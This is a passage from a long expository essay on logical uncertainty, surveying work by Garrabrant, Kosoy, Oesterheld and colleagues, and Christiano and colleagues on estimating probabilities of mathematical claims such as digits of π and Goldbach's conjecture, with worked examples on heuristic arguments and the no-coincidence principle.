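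This definition makes 0.301 the right answer only when no exact model is usable. If a fast program could compute the first digits, it could select only the true sentences. The frequency of truth among the selected sentences would then be 1, so the pattern would not be irreducible.

### Searching for a reference class

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that learns the probability of every irreducible pattern. To assign a probability to sentence number N, it searches for a group of similar sentences, called a reference class, some of which it can already prove or disprove. Any short program X that quickly accepts N defines such a class, made up of everything X accepts.

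The frequency in a class can mislead if N also belongs to a narrower group with a different frequency. The algorithm therefore considers every short program Y that also accepts N and, for each one, counts only sentences that both X and Y accept. It tries to prove or refute these in order and stops at the first one it can't settle in time. If it skipped hard sentences instead, its sample would contain only easy ones.

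Suppose it settles Q sentences and a fraction F of them are true. It then gives each candidate probability P a score, which is the larger of

K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)).

Lower scores are better. The length K(X) penalises complicated reference classes, and the other number measures how far P is from the observed frequency, relative to the difference expected by chance. For each P, the algorithm finds the lowest score over all X for each Y, then takes the highest of these scores over all Y. It outputs the P for which this highest score is lowest.

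Suppose N belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, which a program Z recognises. If P is very close to p, choosing Z as the reference class keeps the score below some constant C whatever Y is, because no Y can select sentences from the pattern with a very different frequency. Now suppose P stays some distance from p, and let Y be Z. Every X of at least C bits has a score of at least C because of its length. Only finitely many programs are shorter, and for each of them the frequency approaches p as the algorithm settles more sentences, so the score of P eventually exceeds C. The algorithm's output must therefore approach p.

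The proof concerns behavior in the limit, which is extremely remote for the original test. The only first digits anyone knows are the 2 of 27 and the 7 of 7,625,597,484,987. Neither is a 1, and two observations are too few to justify assigning a probability of 0.301 to a first digit of 1. A person gets that figure from a general theorem about powers of 3. The algorithm can also learn from other classes, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it finds a good one by the time anyone would want an answer.

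### Adding logical relations

The published version of the paper, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), also titled *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, describes the idea more simply. If a question belongs to a class where the answer has been yes 25% of the time, someone who needs a quick answer should give yes a probability near 0.25. The main limitation noted in the paper is that the algorithm is not designed to satisfy the axioms of probability, even in the limit.

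The algorithm gives each sentence a single probability that never changes, so the probability of a provable sentence S does not approach 1 over time. Instead, the probabilities of S, "not not S", "not not not not S" and so on tend to 1, because these sentences form an irreducible pattern in which every sentence is true. If S is neither provable nor refutable, it is unclear whether the probabilities in this sequence converge.

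*Inductive Coherence* deals with the logical relations that this method neglects. A reasoner in this theory revises its probabilities in stages. Garrabrant and colleagues call it inductively coherent if it meets three conditions, which apply to any list of sentences whose nth member a program can write down in time polynomial in n:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence on a list provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence at stage n converges.
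- If exactly one of the nth sentences on three lists is provably true for every n, their probabilities at stage n add up to 1 in the limit.

These conditions have consequences long before the reasoner can find the relevant proofs. Suppose that, for every n, the nth sentences of two lists are provably equivalent. The third condition applies to the nth sentence of the first list, its negation and a contradiction. It also applies if we replace only that sentence with its equivalent from the second list. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that the two sentences have the same probability in the limit. A reasoner can thus learn, without running either of two programs, that they always give the same answer, even if the proofs of their agreement keep getting longer.

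The modified Demski prior, which draws programs at random and keeps those whose assertions seem consistent, leads to an algorithm that meets all three conditions. But for a digit of π, inductive coherence requires only that the probabilities of the ten possible values add up to 1 in the limit, which doesn't ensure that the individual probabilities are sensible. A reasoner could meet this requirement by assigning 0.1 to each value, or 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the others.

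A reasoner using Demski's original prior can know a frequency and still fail to use it. Suppose the reasoner learns that a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100, and then considers one of those numbers that has no simple relation to the property. It assigns a probability of about 0.5 to the claim that the number has the property, because the prior's random process is about as likely to draw that claim as its negation, and either is compatible with a total of 90%.

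MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of a program that has to choose between the sorting methods quicksort and mergesort for a particular set of data. Running both to compare them would defeat the purpose of choosing. How often quicksort has done better on similar data is relevant, and so is anything the program can deduce about these data. MIRI reported that each kind of pattern had a solution, but that the two solutions were hard to combine.

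By then, Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor had a more general method for frequencies, which treats the task as learning from delayed feedback. The reasoner predicts large computations and learns from small ones, and it may make many predictions before it finds out whether an early one was right. If those predictions all depend on the same unknown fact, a poor forecaster can get them all right by luck. The method therefore judges forecasters on widely spaced predictions, so each result is available before the next prediction counts. The method converges to the right probabilities in the limit, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

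According to MIRI, neither approach seemed to help with the other's problem. The method for frequencies compares a claim with similar claims, while the method for logical relations compares it with claims that imply it or rule it out. There was no common way to combine the two into a single probability. Logical induction provided a way later in 2016, because a trader that exploits frequencies and a trader that exploits logical relations can bet against the same prices.

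### The best estimate a fast program can make

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, took a different approach, which doesn't begin with sentences or with a list of models. Her opening example is a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of ten to one that the number is composite. You can't test it for primality in your head, but you can see that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. By the prime number theorem, a number of this size is prime with a probability of about 0.06. Ruling out the three divisors raises this to

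0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4,

or about 22%. At ten to one, you need a probability of only 9% to break even, so you accept. (You lose, since the number is 271 × 28,099.)

Kosoy's theory makes precise the sense in which 22% was a good answer. It concerns a whole class of questions, such as "is x prime?", together with a probability distribution for each size k from which someone draws the question. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator is a program P that takes x and outputs a number, and its error is the average of

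(P(x) − f(x))²

over the questions of size k. An estimator that runs in polynomial time is optimal if every polynomial-time rival Q satisfies

error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or one over any other power of k. Kosoy also studies versions that allow larger differences.

An estimator minimizes its expected squared error by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Suppose 30% of the answers are yes and the estimator can't tell which. Answering 0.3 every time gives an average squared error of 0.21, while answering 0.5 gives 0.25 and answering 0 gives 0.3.

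The optimal estimator need not put any weight on an exact model. Kosoy shows that if one-way functions exist, the constant 1/2 is optimal for some problems. In such a problem, the question is the output of a one-way function, and the answer is a hard-to-recover bit of information about the input. An exact model exists, since one could search through all the inputs, but no polynomial-time estimator has an error noticeably below 1/4. The estimator doesn't get 1/2 by averaging over models, and it may have no list of models at all.

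These estimates still behave much like probabilities. Under some technical assumptions, they are calibrated, so about 30 to 40% of the questions that get an estimate between 0.3 and 0.4 have the answer yes. Estimates for mutually exclusive claims add, and estimates for suitably independent claims multiply. Two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average, so it makes sense to speak of the probability a fast reasoner should give a typical question.

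They can also handle some questions with false premises. In standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, so it gives no sensible answer to what a digit of π would be if a false claim about π were true. Kosoy shows that if it is hard enough to tell that the premise is false, the conditional estimates are still well defined, up to a small average difference.

An optimal estimator doesn't always exist, but if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, there is a general way to find an estimator that is optimal in a somewhat weaker sense. The method tries every program up to a certain length on a large sample, with a time limit, and uses the one with the smallest error. A reasoner facing the pseudorandom generator can do this by choosing its own seeds, running the generator on them and checking how well each program predicts the results. It would learn that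 none of the programs beats one half by much, but not which seed is producing the outputs in front of it.

The average over questions is essential. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as whether the digit of π at position 10^k is a 7. At every size, either "always yes" or "always no" has zero error. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both, so its error must be close to zero. The constant 1/10 therefore isn't optimal for this problem, and if no fast program can compute the digits, no fast estimator is optimal. The constant can be optimal if we draw the position at random from all the numbers with k digits. If a tenth of the digits of π at those positions are 7s, the constant's error is 0.09, compared with 0.1 for "always no".

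### Judging hypotheses by their promises

A reasoner usually wants probabilities in order to make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) leaves out the probabilities and studies how an agent with limited computing power should learn to choose. In each round, the agent picks one of several options and estimates the reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

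The agent considers a list of hypotheses, for instance all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not be higher than its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. To get it, the agent must follow the hypothesis's recommendation in infinitely many rounds, and the rewards in those rounds must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

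Betting on π shows how the requirements work together. In round t, the agent can take either a fixed payment x or a bet that pays the binary digit of π at position 2^t (0 or 1). One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. The payment is always x, so the agent can't go on estimating less than that. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is 0.01 more than promised. After a million tests, the total paid would exceed the total promised by about 10,000, with chance variations of around 500. The agent therefore has to raise its estimate to at least 0.49.

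The same argument works for 0.499 and every other number below one half. In the long run, the agent has to estimate at least the larger of x and one half, and because it is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much. To do so, it must almost always bet on π when x is below one half and take the payment when x is above it. The theory therefore leads to the same choices as assigning a probability of one half.

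An exact model of the digits would also keep its promises, but it isn't on the list because it takes too long to run. If someone found a fast way to compute the digits, a hypothesis that used it could promise 1 whenever the digit was a 1 and always keep that promise. The agent could then reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. A usable exact model therefore has a lasting influence on the agent in this theory, although the agent never assigns it a probability.

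Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so it loses wealth if it promises too much. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance in every round, which in the paper's example is 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. These allowances add up to infinity for each hypothesis, so one that has failed in the past will eventually be able to bid enough to be tested again.

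With the example allowance, hypothesis 100 would have to wait more than 10^4,000 rounds before its allowance alone let it bid 1. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the requirements and shortens the wait to about 25 million rounds, but it lets the agent overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

The theory also assumes that the agent sees each reward before the next round. By round 100, the bet on π concerns a digit near position 10^30, and nobody has a computer that could find that digit to settle the bet. The agent can learn from digits too hard for it to compute only if someone else can compute them. In that respect, the theory is less suited to remote digits than methods that allow for delayed feedback.

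### Whether a frequency abandons a model known to be right

One might object that all these methods discard knowledge. A reasoner with a correct program for π knows exactly which rule produces the digits. If it predicts each digit using its frequency of 1/10, it seems to prefer a crude summary to the truth.

But the reasoner can use the frequency and still be certain that the program is exact, because they can't get a digit from an exact program unless they can run it that far. Kosoy's number plate example also shows that a good estimate can use part of an exact method. Trial division by every possible factor would settle whether 7614829 is prime. You had time to try only three primes, which raised your probability that it is prime from 6% to 22%. Continuing to the 58th prime, 271, would have settled the question.

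The objection is right about a reasoner that keeps only the frequency. An observer who has watched the pseudorandom generator for a thousand bits, but remembers only that about half were ones, can't check a seed that someone later offers against the past outputs. An observer who kept the outputs can quickly run the generator from that seed and compare. If the seed reproduces all thousand bits, its weight relative to a fair-coin model rises from 2^-128 to 2^872. The tiny constant probability is therefore worth keeping, even if it makes no difference to predictions until someone else has done the search.

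A summary that is right about each output can still be wrong about long strings. A reasoner that gives every future bit a probability of one half, and multiplies these probabilities, gives each 200-bit string a probability of 2^-200. Yet it knows that the generator has only 2^128 seeds and so can produce at most 2^128 such strings. If it runs the generator on an untested seed and gets a string s, it should give s a probability of about 2^-128, which is 2^72 times higher. It can make this correction for every seed it has time to try, but it can try far too few seeds to improve its next prediction.

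### The three test computations

The Goldbach checker's model, "always 1", is usable because it is easy to find and quick to run. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the sentences "the checker outputs 1 on input n" form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the Benford algorithm's probabilities for them tend to 1. In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, following a hypothesis that recommends betting on 1 and promises the full reward would then always earn that reward.

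But the same sentences would form an irreducible pattern with probability 1 even if the conjecture had a single enormous counterexample. High confidence in the outputs therefore doesn't show that the model is exact, and these theories help little with the conjecture itself. Kosoy doubts that there is a meaningful probability for such general claims, since no fixed amount of computation is sure to settle a bet on them. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could in practice determine what odds we should accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

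These methods are best suited to cases like the remote digits of π, where they support a probability of 1/10 for each value from 0 to 9. As with logical induction, this assumes, without proof, that no fast program can predict the digits better, and the guarantees don't cover the 10^100th digit on its own.

Whether the contrary program can be predicted depends on whether the reasoner has to be fixed in advance. If P is a polynomial-time estimator, its contrary program also runs in polynomial time, so another estimator can run that program and predict it perfectly. Kosoy's definition allows a different estimator for each problem, so the contrary program shows only that no single estimator is optimal for all of them.

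Oesterheld and colleagues want one agent that can face any sequence of decisions, so they can't avoid the program this way. They prove that an agent covering every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit must generally exceed that limit. Otherwise, some hypothesis within the limit could always predict a reward of 1 for an option the agent doesn't choose, and the agent would never test that hypothesis. Their construction needs only slightly more time than the limit.

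They also consider a bet that works like the contrary program. One option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's code chooses the certain payment and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that takes the second option therefore always gets nothing. When the agent follows the hypothesis that recommends the certain payment and promises 0.5, it always receives 0.5, so it learns to take that payment almost every time.

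## The heuristic-argument case: probability should follow the reasons for agreement

Two programs can have identical outputs so far and yet warrant very different confidence that the pattern will continue. Suppose the Goldbach checker and a second program have each printed a billion 1s. The second program feeds n into SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and prints 0 if the result begins with 40 zeros and 1 otherwise. About one result in a trillion begins with 40 zeros, so a run of a billion 1s is unsurprising, but anyone who has read the code will expect a 0 eventually. A reasoner that looks only at the outputs has to treat the two programs alike.

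*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) argues that we can often make such estimates by deduction, much as we write proofs, but without reaching certainty. On this view, the probability that m and f always agree should depend on arguments about why they would agree, as well as on how often they have agreed so far.

### The presumption of independence

These arguments rely on a default assumption. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we treat them as independent and multiply:

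P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. As soon as we notice a connection between A and B, we drop the presumption and revise the estimate.

Their main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/ln² N, so there should be about N/ln² N pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it. Some connections between the two statements are known. For instance, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

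The presumption of independence also assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of uncertainty. One is chance, since a short interval may contain more or fewer twin primes than expected. The other is that someone may notice a connection that changes the estimate completely. The calculated probabilities account only for chance.

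### From arguments to a number

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for uncertain arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a set of arguments and either a statement or a formula for a quantity, and returns a probability for the statement or an expected value for the quantity. Without any arguments, it returns a default guess. It has to combine several arguments because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, doesn't settle the question.

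The equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ shows how arguments revise an estimate. We can assume b is no larger than a, so a⁴ + b⁴ is one of the a⁴ whole numbers from a⁴ + 1 to 2a⁴. Exactly a of these have the form a⁴ + b⁴, and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If the two properties are independent, the chance that some number has both is about 0.19/a². Adding these chances over every a, with the number of fourth powers rounded down each time, gives a 2.8% chance that the equation has a solution in positive whole numbers.

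Someone then checks a = 6 and finds no solution, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Doubling or tripling a solution gives another solution, so only those without a common factor should count separately, and this correction lowers the estimate to 1.4%. The estimate then rises to 1.7% because both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range. Finally, it rises to 2.2% because fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5.

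Fermat proved that there is no solution, so the last two arguments moved the estimate in the wrong direction even though both were sound. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good.

Christiano and colleagues would like an estimator to have six properties, but they know of none that has all six. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates of its terms. For every proof that a quantity is at least zero, there should be an argument that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates.

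Their best attempt follows averages and correlations through a calculation, and treats every correlation it isn't tracking as zero. It has all the properties except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The averages of XY and YZ are both 0.9, and the average of XZ is unknown, so the method takes it to be 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

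1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

But a square can't be negative. A sensible repair in this case is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y. The average of XZ is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes 0.42. For relations among larger groups of quantities, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in running time. Replacing every negative estimate with zero is quick, but a simple version of this breaks the rule about sums.

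Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies the same two requirements, on sums and on proofs, for circuits built from logic gates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### When agreement can last forever

Suppose the arguments give a chance ε_n that m and f disagree on input n. Every ε_n is below 1, and we presume that the disagreements are independent. The probability of permanent agreement is then

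(1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2)(1 − ε_3)...

This product is positive exactly when the sum ε_1 + ε_2 + ε_3 + ... is finite.

The proof starts from the fact that 1 − ε is never more than e^-ε, so the product of the first N factors is at most e^-S, where S is the sum of the first N chances. If S grows without limit, the product tends to zero. If the sum is finite, the chances after some point add up to less than 1/2. The probability of at least one disagreement after that point can't exceed their sum, so the probability of no disagreement after it is more than 1/2. Only finitely many factors come earlier, and all of them are positive, so the whole product is positive.

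Consider two cases that start from n = 2. If ε_n = 1/n², each factor equals (n − 1)(n + 1)/n². Most of the terms cancel, and the product up to N is

(N + 1)/(2N),

which tends to one half. If ε_n = 1/n, each factor is (n − 1)/n, and the product up to N is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

which vanishes.

These probabilities apply before any outputs arrive. Once m has matched f up to N, only later disagreements matter. In the 1/n² case, the probability of permanent agreement rises to N/(N + 1), which is 99% when N = 99. In the 1/n case, N/(N + 1) is only the probability that the next output will match, and the probability of permanent agreement is still zero, as it is under Laplace's rule of succession.

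The independence assumption matters here. If a single coin flip decides whether m and f agree on everything or disagree on everything, then ε_n is 1/2 for every n and the sum is infinite, but the probability of permanent agreement is still 1/2. A shared reason for all the agreements can therefore give an exact model constant probability even when multiplying the separate chances, as if they were independent, would not.

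### The calculation for Goldbach's conjecture

There are about E/2 ways to split an even number E into two positive whole numbers. If both parts are prime with a probability of about 1/ln² E, then E should have about

E/(2 ln² E)

pairs of primes that add up to it. Presuming independence again, the chance that it has none is about e raised to minus that number. A LessWrong essay, *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct*, uses this formula. The exponent grows almost as fast as E, so the chances of failure shrink very quickly and have a finite sum. The essay finds that, if the conjecture holds up to 1,000, the probability that it holds for all larger numbers is 0.9961.

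The formula is inaccurate for small numbers. It predicts 2.4 pairs for 100, which has six. One reader of the essay calculated that the formula gives the conjecture a probability of only about 10^-15 if we start from the smallest numbers.

In the 1920s, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proposed a better formula, which accounts for connections such as the fact that if two numbers add up to an even number and one is odd, so is the other. For 100 it predicts about seven pairs. A refined version has been extremely accurate, according to *Goldbach conjecture verification*, an account of a computing project run by Tomás Oliveira e Silva and others. For even numbers up to 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, its error never exceeds 401,900 pairs, with each pair counted in both orders. Even numbers near 2^40 have at least about two billion pairs, counted the same way.

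By April 2012 the project had tested every even number up to 4 × 10^18 and found no exception. This took the equivalent of about 782 years on a single processor core. An unreviewed preprint, *Empirical Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture Beyond Four Quintillion* (2025), claims to extend the range to 6 × 10^18, but the earlier result is much better documented.

At E = 4 × 10^18, the simple formula gives about 1.1 × 10^15 pairs. The estimated chance of any later exception is therefore about e^(−1.1 × 10^15), a decimal with more than 470 trillion zeros before its first nonzero digit. Including every later even number hardly changes this estimate, and Hardy and Littlewood's formula gives an even smaller one.

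Offering bets at those odds would be a mistake, because the number measures only the risk that the conjecture fails by bad luck. The primes could also have some unknown structure that leaves a huge even number without any pairs. That risk is surely much greater, although nobody knows how to calculate it.

The project's records do provide some evidence against such a structure. For every even number from 6 to 4 × 10^18, the project found the pair with the smallest possible prime, and that prime was never larger than 9,781, so no number came close to failing. The checker's outputs don't show this, because they are 1 for any number with at least one pair.

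### When hidden structure defeats the estimate

For cubes, the same kind of argument gives a badly wrong answer. Suppose a program takes a and prints 1 if a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution with b no larger than a, and 0 otherwise. The candidate model is "always 0". The calculation used for fourth powers gives a chance of about 0.26/a that the output is 1. The sum of these chances over all a is infinite, so the estimated probability that the model is exact is zero. But the model is exact, because the equation has no solutions.

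Christiano and colleagues describe how someone might discover the mistake. The argument gives an estimate of about three solutions up to a million, but a search finds none. That would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so it is suspicious but not decisive. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. With more work, one can show that every large solution comes from smaller ones in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

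A reasoner might conclude that it is safer to trust the record. But Leonhard Euler's conjecture of 1769, that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, shows the opposite danger. For a given d, there are roughly d³ choices for the other three numbers, and their sums are spread over a range proportional to d⁴. The chance of a solution is again proportional to 1/d, so there should be infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. The model "no solution" is right for every d up to 422,480 and then fails, because

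95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Nobody knew of a counterexample for Euler's equation until 1988. For both Euler's equation and cubes, the chance of a solution shrinks like 1/n and a long search finds nothing. The heuristic is right about Euler's equation and wrong about cubes, but the outputs alone do little to distinguish the two cases.

### The no-coincidence principle

When m and f keep agreeing although the known arguments make this very unlikely, a mathematician will suspect that there is a reason. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements*, Gowers (2023) generalizes this into the principle that a surprising mathematical statement won't be true unless there is a reason for it. He argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement probable, they are judging how likely it is that such a reason exists.

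For example, if 3s made up 11% of the digits of π, there ought to be some explanation, and probably some sign of it in the first million digits. Since there is no such sign, mathematicians believe, without a proof, that the digits are evenly distributed.

Bayes' rule shows how long agreement can point to an undiscovered reason. Suppose we initially give a 1% chance that some reason makes m and f agree forever. Otherwise, they agree up to N with probability 1/N, as in the second case above. After 10,000 outputs without a disagreement, the probability of a reason is

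0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/10,000),

or about 99%. For cubes, where luck alone would give the observed record a probability of 5%, the same initial 1% rises only to about 17%. Since the initial 1% never shrinks while the outputs match, a reasoner who allows for undiscovered reasons can keep constant probability on a model to which the known arguments give zero.

Some permanent agreements need no reason. When the website Edge asked people what they believed but couldn't prove, the physicist Freeman Dyson answered that if you write a power of two backwards, you never get a power of five. If the digits behave as though they were random, the total chance of an exception among powers of two above a billion is less than one in a billion, and the smaller ones are easy to check. Dyson thought the statement was true only because the odds favoured it, and unprovable for the same reason. His statement could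 be true without violating Gowers's principle, because its truth would not be surprising.

There are also so many mathematical statements that some surprising ones must be true by luck. Gowers therefore restricts the principle to statements that are sufficiently natural, and suggests criteria for naturalness. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper, would use the length of the statement instead. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, so only a larger number would need an explanation.

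### A version that could be proved false

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* replaced the informal idea with a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits have 3n input and 3n output bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

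For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 1/1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of finding none is about e^-1024, or less than 10^-444. But some circuits have no such cases for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

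According to the conjecture, there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice and accepts or rejects the circuit. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice serves as a heuristic argument because it can identify whatever structure explains the property.

The Center's first attempt used the property of printing 1 on every input, which made the problem too easy. A program could test the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it always saw a 1. Random tests are much less useful for the final version because, for a typical random circuit without the property, only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs shows that the property fails. For n = 100, a tester would almost certainly never find such an input.

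If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. The weaker version is easier to believe, but the Center thinks it's probably impossible to prove even if it is true, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. Its researchers hope to explain the behaviour of neural networks in this sense, and say they might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

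There seems to have been little progress since then, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a proof of the conjecture or a counterexample. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. One sceptic predicts, in notes titled *refuting NCP*, that the principle will hold for many systems that are easy to compress, but not in general.

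### Whose arguments count

An obvious objection is that these probabilities depend on which arguments someone has found. Before mathematicians knew the identity for cubes, the estimate gave an exact model probability zero, even though nothing was wrong with the model. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can also mislead the estimator, much as Demski's trolls mislead a Bayesian.

Christiano and colleagues accept that estimates can be wrong at any given moment, but they hope for a guarantee about where the arguments eventually lead. They call an estimator sound if, whatever arguments someone has presented against a true statement, there is a further argument that raises its probability above some fixed positive number.

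They also suggest how large that number should be. There are at most 2^k statements shorter than k bits. If a well-calibrated estimator gives some of these a probability below 2^-k, we should expect no more than about one of them to be true. A true statement of k bits should therefore seldom end up with a probability far below 2^-k. The probability that m is an exact model would then have a lower bound much like the one from the universal prior. But this bound does not help a reasoner until someone finds the argument that restores the probability.

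Soundness is easy to achieve in uninteresting ways. A logical inductor never lets the probability of an unrefuted statement tend to zero, whether or not there is any reason to believe it. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that is sound because such a reason always exists. The hardest cases they know are statements that powerful systems of axioms are consistent. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly will. It is unclear whether the structure of the axioms provides a strong enough argument for consistency to outweigh this.

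A more practical objection is that nobody can yet run the kind of estimator Christiano and colleagues want. Mathematicians decide informally which arguments to accept, and they may be too generous to those that support what they already believe. Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled from a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because they judged the arguments themselves, without a formal standard.

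A reasoner can still learn from the record. If twin primes stopped appearing, Christiano and colleagues would eventually stop betting on new ones, whatever the heuristic argument predicted. They also regard a thousand successful random tests of a circuit as stronger evidence that it usually prints 1 than any heuristic argument. But tests can't easily distinguish very small chances of failure. Telling a chance of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512 would take about 2^256 tests. Whether agreement can last forever depends on how quickly such tiny chances shrink, and we have to look at how the computation works to estimate that. A logical inductor could learn from experience to rely on heuristic arguments of this kind, but it would not identify a good one the first time it encountered one.

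### Applying the view to the test computations

For the Goldbach checker, heuristic arguments support a high probability that "always 1" is an exact model, not just that it will predict the next output correctly. No other method so far gives the conjecture itself a probability this high without a proof. The probability depends heavily on the program's code. The hash program at the start of this section has the same chance of printing 0 for every n, so the chances sum to infinity and "always 1" has probability zero of being exact, unless SHA-256 has some structure that nobody has noticed.

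Once an estimator that respects proofs receives a proof that two programs for π agree, it should give their agreement probability 1. For an unexplained third program, the default chance of matching any given digit of π is 1/10. A hundred matches in a row would then have probability 10^-100, so it would be reasonable to look in the program's code for the reason for the matches. Nobody has an argument that favours any of the ten values for the 10^100th digit, so each keeps a probability of 1/10.

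A contrary program can also defeat a heuristic estimator if a fixed rule determines which arguments the estimator receives for each input. The program uses the rule to find those arguments, runs the estimator on them and prints the output given the lower probability. Adding the record of that run to the arguments would correct the estimate, but only after the prediction is due. Christiano and colleagues show by a similar construction that no estimator can lead to certainty about every true statement. They know of no such construction that rules out soundness, so every true claim that a model is exact might keep a positive probability once the estimator has all the relevant arguments.

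## Whole models or partial models: what should carry the weight

Under Bayes' rule, an exact model never loses weight, provided that it predicts everything the reasoner observes. Suppose a reasoner observes both the Goldbach checker's outputs and the weather. The rule "always 1" may be an exact model of the checker, but it is only a partial model of these observations because it doesn't predict the weather. To apply Bayes' rule, the reasoner has to combine it with weather forecasts. If those are poor, the combined model loses weight, even though the checker has never printed a 0.

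Some researchers conclude that partial models should carry the weight. Others would keep whole models and look for a better prior.

### When no model on the list is right

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the term realizability for the assumption that the prior gives the true environment some positive probability. They doubt that a reasoner who is part of the environment can satisfy it. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the reasoner, which would be as big as the reasoner. The environment may also react to the model. In their example, someone has to map the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. The contrary program likewise does something other than what was predicted.

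Without realizability, dominance still limits how much worse the reasoner's predictions can be than those of any model on its list. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the reasoner's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden causes may be wrong, and its posterior may oscillate forever.

A fair coin illustrates the oscillation. Suppose the only two models on the list give heads probabilities of 40% and 60%. Each extra head multiplies the weight of the 60% model relative to the other by 1.5, so the reasoner is 99% sure of the 60% model when heads lead by 12, and 99% sure of the 40% model when tails lead by 12. If the flips continue forever, the reasoner will almost certainly reach both states infinitely many times.

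Under logical uncertainty, it isn't clear what it means for the right model to be among the hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of the world, yet only be able to work out the consequences roughly. In mathematics, no computable prior respects all the consequences of the axioms, so a computable prior contains no fully correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant say this is why trolls can cause wild swings in belief.

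### A pattern in every second bit

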